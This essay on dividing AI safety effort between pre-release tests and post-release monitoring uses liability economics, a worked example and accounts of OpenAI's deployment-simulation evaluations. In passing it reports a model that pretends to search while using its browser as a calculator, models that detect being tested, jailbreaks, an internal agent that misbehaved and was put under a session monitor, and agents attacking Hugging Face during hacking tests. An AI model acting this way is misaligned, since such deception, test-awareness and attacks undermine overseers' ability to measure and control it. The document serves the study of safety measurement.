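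## Dividing a measurement budget between tests and monitoring

A developer or government that wants both tests and monitoring has to decide how much to spend on each. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the closely related question of whether to make a dangerous activity safer by regulating it in advance or by making people pay for the harm they cause.

### Rules before harm and payment after it

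Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that four factors should decide the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the first three into a model. Society wants a company to choose the spending on care, *x*, that minimises

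*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm it would do. A company that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something smaller:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is everything the company owns. Suppose an accident would do £1 billion of harm, the company owns £200 million, and the chance of a suit is one half. The company expects to pay £100 million per accident, so it takes care as if the accident would do a tenth of the harm.

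Regulation avoids this problem because the company has to meet the standard whatever it expects to pay in damages. But Shavell's regulator knows only the average harm, and so sets one standard that is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation works better than liability if lawsuits are unlikely, if companies can't pay damages, or if they are all about equally dangerous, and liability works better otherwise. Using both is usually better than using either alone, because the standard sets a minimum and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous companies above it. The minimum can then be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone.

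Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Under negligence law, a company pays only if a court decides that it was less careful than it should have been. With a new technology, nobody knows how much care a court will require. The company takes too little care because an extra safety measure barely changes its chances in court, and it might have escaped paying anyway. A minimum standard corrects this. If the required level of care is well known, however, a little extra care makes the company almost safe from lawsuits, so it may take too much care, in which case a minimum standard makes things worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) supply a missing premise in a comment on the paper.

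Regulation and liability depend on testing and monitoring for information. A regulator can use tests to identify which models are more dangerous, so that one standard doesn't have to fit them all. Monitoring makes it more likely that a developer will be sued for harm its model causes, because a victim who can't trace the harm to a model can't sue its developer.

Whether developers or governments know more about an AI risk depends on the harm. Developers know their models, but Raman and colleagues point out that developers have limited ability to foresee how others will modify and use them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that some harms emerge only in real use, so preventing harm in advance is not enough and the law needs better ways to respond afterwards. A government may know things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon. In an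 extension of the model, Shavell shows that in such cases a standard can correct for companies' underestimates of the risk.

Ordinary harms differ from catastrophes in whether the developer can pay for them. A developer with $500 billion could compensate the victims of a year of bad medical advice. If its model contributed to a pandemic that cost $5 trillion, it could pay at most a tenth of that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes liability as working in practice through insurance, and an insurer has its own reasons to demand precautions. But insurers can run out of money too. Money also cannot fully compensate someone who has died, and *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that the best policy in such cases may combine rules with liability.

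Lawsuits over misuse are also uncertain. Even if a hospital learns that its attackers used AI, the developer can argue that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow that defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, so that developers with weak safeguards couldn't use it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports another argument for acting early, which is that AI harms may be latent and so leave nobody ready to sue.

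*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from tort claims over their users' misuse, though not from claims over an internal model that escapes and harms outsiders. This would deliberately reduce *q*, the chance of a suit, to almost zero for misuse, so preventing misuse would depend almost entirely on rules that apply before release.

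These conditions favour liability and monitoring for ordinary failures, and regulation and testing for catastrophes. In the 1987 draft of their paper, Kolstad and colleagues suggested using regulation alone where no suit could succeed, for instance when a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear but people suspect they could be catastrophic. A lower minimum standard is hard to justify for catastrophes because the threat of a lawsuit does little to make up for it.

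### A year with two hazards

This example covers one year and uses invented numbers. Hazard A is a steady harm, such as bad advice, that causes 1,000 units of harm a month. Tests before release catch it 20% of the time, and the developer then fixes it. Monitoring reveals it after two months, and the harm then falls by 80%. Hazard B is a catastrophe with a 1% chance of causing 1,000,000 units of harm. Tests catch it 60% of the time, and monitoring catches it 5% of the time.

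| Expected loss | Hazard A | Hazard B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| Tests only | 9,600 | 4,000 | 13,600 |
| Monitoring only | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Both | 3,200 | 3,800 | 7,000 |

With monitoring only, for example, hazard A causes 1,000 units of harm in each of the first two months and 200 in each of the other ten. The last row assumes that tests and monitoring fail independently. This assumption matters little for hazard B, whose total would be 7,200 even if monitoring caught only what the tests would have caught.

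Testing alone and monitoring alone have almost the same expected loss overall, but they carry different risks of catastrophe. In a year without a catastrophe, which is nearly every year, a developer that only monitors loses 4,000 units, while one that only tests expects to lose 9,600. Anyone who judged by those years would cut the testing budget. Over ten years, though, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9% with monitoring alone and 4% with testing alone.

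Each method is worth adding to the other if it costs less than about 6,500 units a year. For a developer that already has both, raising the share of catastrophes that tests catch from 60% to 70% would save 950 units, while spotting hazard A after one month instead of two would save 640. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% instead of 1%, the better tests would save only 95 units, but the faster monitoring would still save 640. So people who agree on everything except the chance of a catastrophe can still want to spend the next unit differently.

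### The price of a false alarm

The calculations so far assume that the tests never stop a harmless model. If they wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, a gate for hazard B alone is worthwhile only if the loss from a needless delay is below about 60,600 units. This threshold is the 6,000 units the gate saves divided by the 9.9% chance of a needless delay. If the tests catch only 20% of catastrophes, the threshold falls to about 20,200 units.

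About 94% of the models this gate flags are harmless, which would make it unpopular even when it was worth having. If a second, more careful test of the flagged models cleared three quarters of the false alarms without clearing any dangerous model, the gate would be worth having as long as a delay cost less than about 242,000 units. Making the original test perfect at catching catastrophes, with the same false alarms, would raise the gate's current limit only to about 101,000. Testers who want to keep their gate should probably reduce false alarms first.

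### What each camp would change

The camps would object to different inputs. The table leaves out false alarms and the cost of the measurement itself.

| Changed assumption | Who might make it | Tests only | Monitoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard B has a 3% chance | Supporters of gates | 21,600 | 32,500 | 14,600 |
| Monitoring needs six months to reveal hazard A | Supporters of gates | 13,600 | 16,700 | 9,560 |
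| Tests catch hazard B 20% of the time | Narayanan and Kapoor | 17,600 | 13,500 | 10,800 |
| Stronger defences halve the damage from hazard B | Narayanan and Kapoor | 11,600 | 8,750 | 5,100 |
| Half of hazard B's risk comes before the release tests | Supporters of measurement inside the developer | 16,600 | 13,750 | 10,100 |

Williams and Scurrell would lower the figure for how often tests catch hazard A. They argue that harms such as dependence on a chatbot build up over months of conversation, so a fixed test of a model's answers can't detect them even in principle. If tests never catch hazard A, the total with testing alone rises from 13,600 to 16,000.

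Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to entering any figure for the chance of a catastrophe, since they don't think anyone can estimate it. The example partly supports them, because tests alone give a lower loss than monitoring alone only if that chance is above about 1.02%, and nobody can measure it precisely enough to tell whether it is. But doing both gives the lowest loss in every row, so people need to agree on the chance only to decide how to split the money, not to decide whether to fund both.

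### Tests made from real conversations

Testing and monitoring, which the example treats as separate, can improve each other. OpenAI published a way to do this, called production evaluations, in December 2025, and a fuller study the following June. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next answer. An automated grader counts how often the answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and these rates serve as forecasts. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model to check how accurate the forecasts were.

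OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations. For types of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts. The method's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

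The method also makes models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, while it classified almost all of the traditional tests correctly.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive, and overall did no better than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. They also revised the forecasts after the release, though before looking at the results, so the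 forecasts were not strictly made in advance.

Rare failures are harder to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a much more capable model. The method should therefore help a lot with hazard A and very little with hazard B.

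Simulated testing may be more useful for agents inside OpenAI. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another model imitate the agent's tools, based on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A model that tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

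Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Outsiders could still use the WildChat forecasts as a rough check on a developer's own figures.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also give a model to a few people, watch what happens, and expand access only if the results are good enough. If only a tenth of users had the model during the first two months of the example, hazard A would cause 2,200 units of harm under monitoring alone, instead of 4,000. The reduction would be smaller if the problem took longer to notice with fewer users.

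The developer should decide in advance how many failures would make it stop the release, because a company that wants to launch can otherwise dismiss the failures as chance. Suppose it can accept one serious failure per 1,000 users, so it gives the model to 1,000 people and plans to stop if it sees five or more. The probability of stopping is about 0.4% if the true rate is one failure per 1,000 users, and about 90% if it is eight.

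OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a cycle inside the company. Staff had limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and has since adjusted the monitor, which was cautious at first, to make fewer unnecessary interruptions.

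The two kinds of measurement ought to work together like this, but OpenAI doesn't mention setting a rule in advance for when to pause. In its account, published on 20 July, it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access. Its agents had started attacking Hugging Face nine days before publication, during a set of hacking tests, but the account doesn't include the attack. Stopping rules need to cover a company's tests as well as its staff's everyday use.

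Staging does little against hazard B, because a thousand careful early users are unlikely to include the one person who wants to start an epidemic. Staging also doesn't work for an open-weight model.

### Letting incidents correct the tests

Rao and colleagues recommend using what monitoring finds to improve tests before release. Among other benefits, this shows how good the tests are. If a developer's tests catch three serious problems before a release and monitoring finds 12 more afterwards, the tests caught at most 20%, and less if monitoring missed any. A developer that set its threshold assuming its tests caught 60% should then lower the threshold or demand stronger safeguards.

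New tests based on incidents can easily become too narrow, because a model trained on an incident until it passes the resulting test may have learned to handle only that incident. OpenAI reports, however, that improvement on its incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use. A developer could check this more strictly by reserving some incidents for testing. For hazard B, there may be no incidents to learn from.

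### Choosing outcomes before launch

Monitoring is much more informative if someone has decided beforehand what to count. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which starts from the claim people will want to make about a system and sets out the evidence that claim requires. They warn that it may be impossible to find out later how much people used a system, and under what conditions, if nobody recorded this from the start.

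Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system that drafts prescriptions makes patients safer. Before switching it on, the hospital should define a serious error, then count those errors and the total number of prescriptions for six months. It could also introduce the system on some wards before others, for comparison. If it starts counting only after the first complaint, it may know how many errors followed the launch but not whether there were more than before.

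Fixing the measures in advance also makes it harder to choose flattering ones later. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring method before they saw the results for GPT-5.4. They later found that a copying error in one of the registered figures had made their method look better than it was. Because they had committed to a comparison, they had to report that the correction weakened their result.

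A company can still choose flattering measures at the start, so Lin and colleagues want it to disclose its definitions and let others repeat the analysis where possible. Someone still has to read the complaints that don't fit any category.
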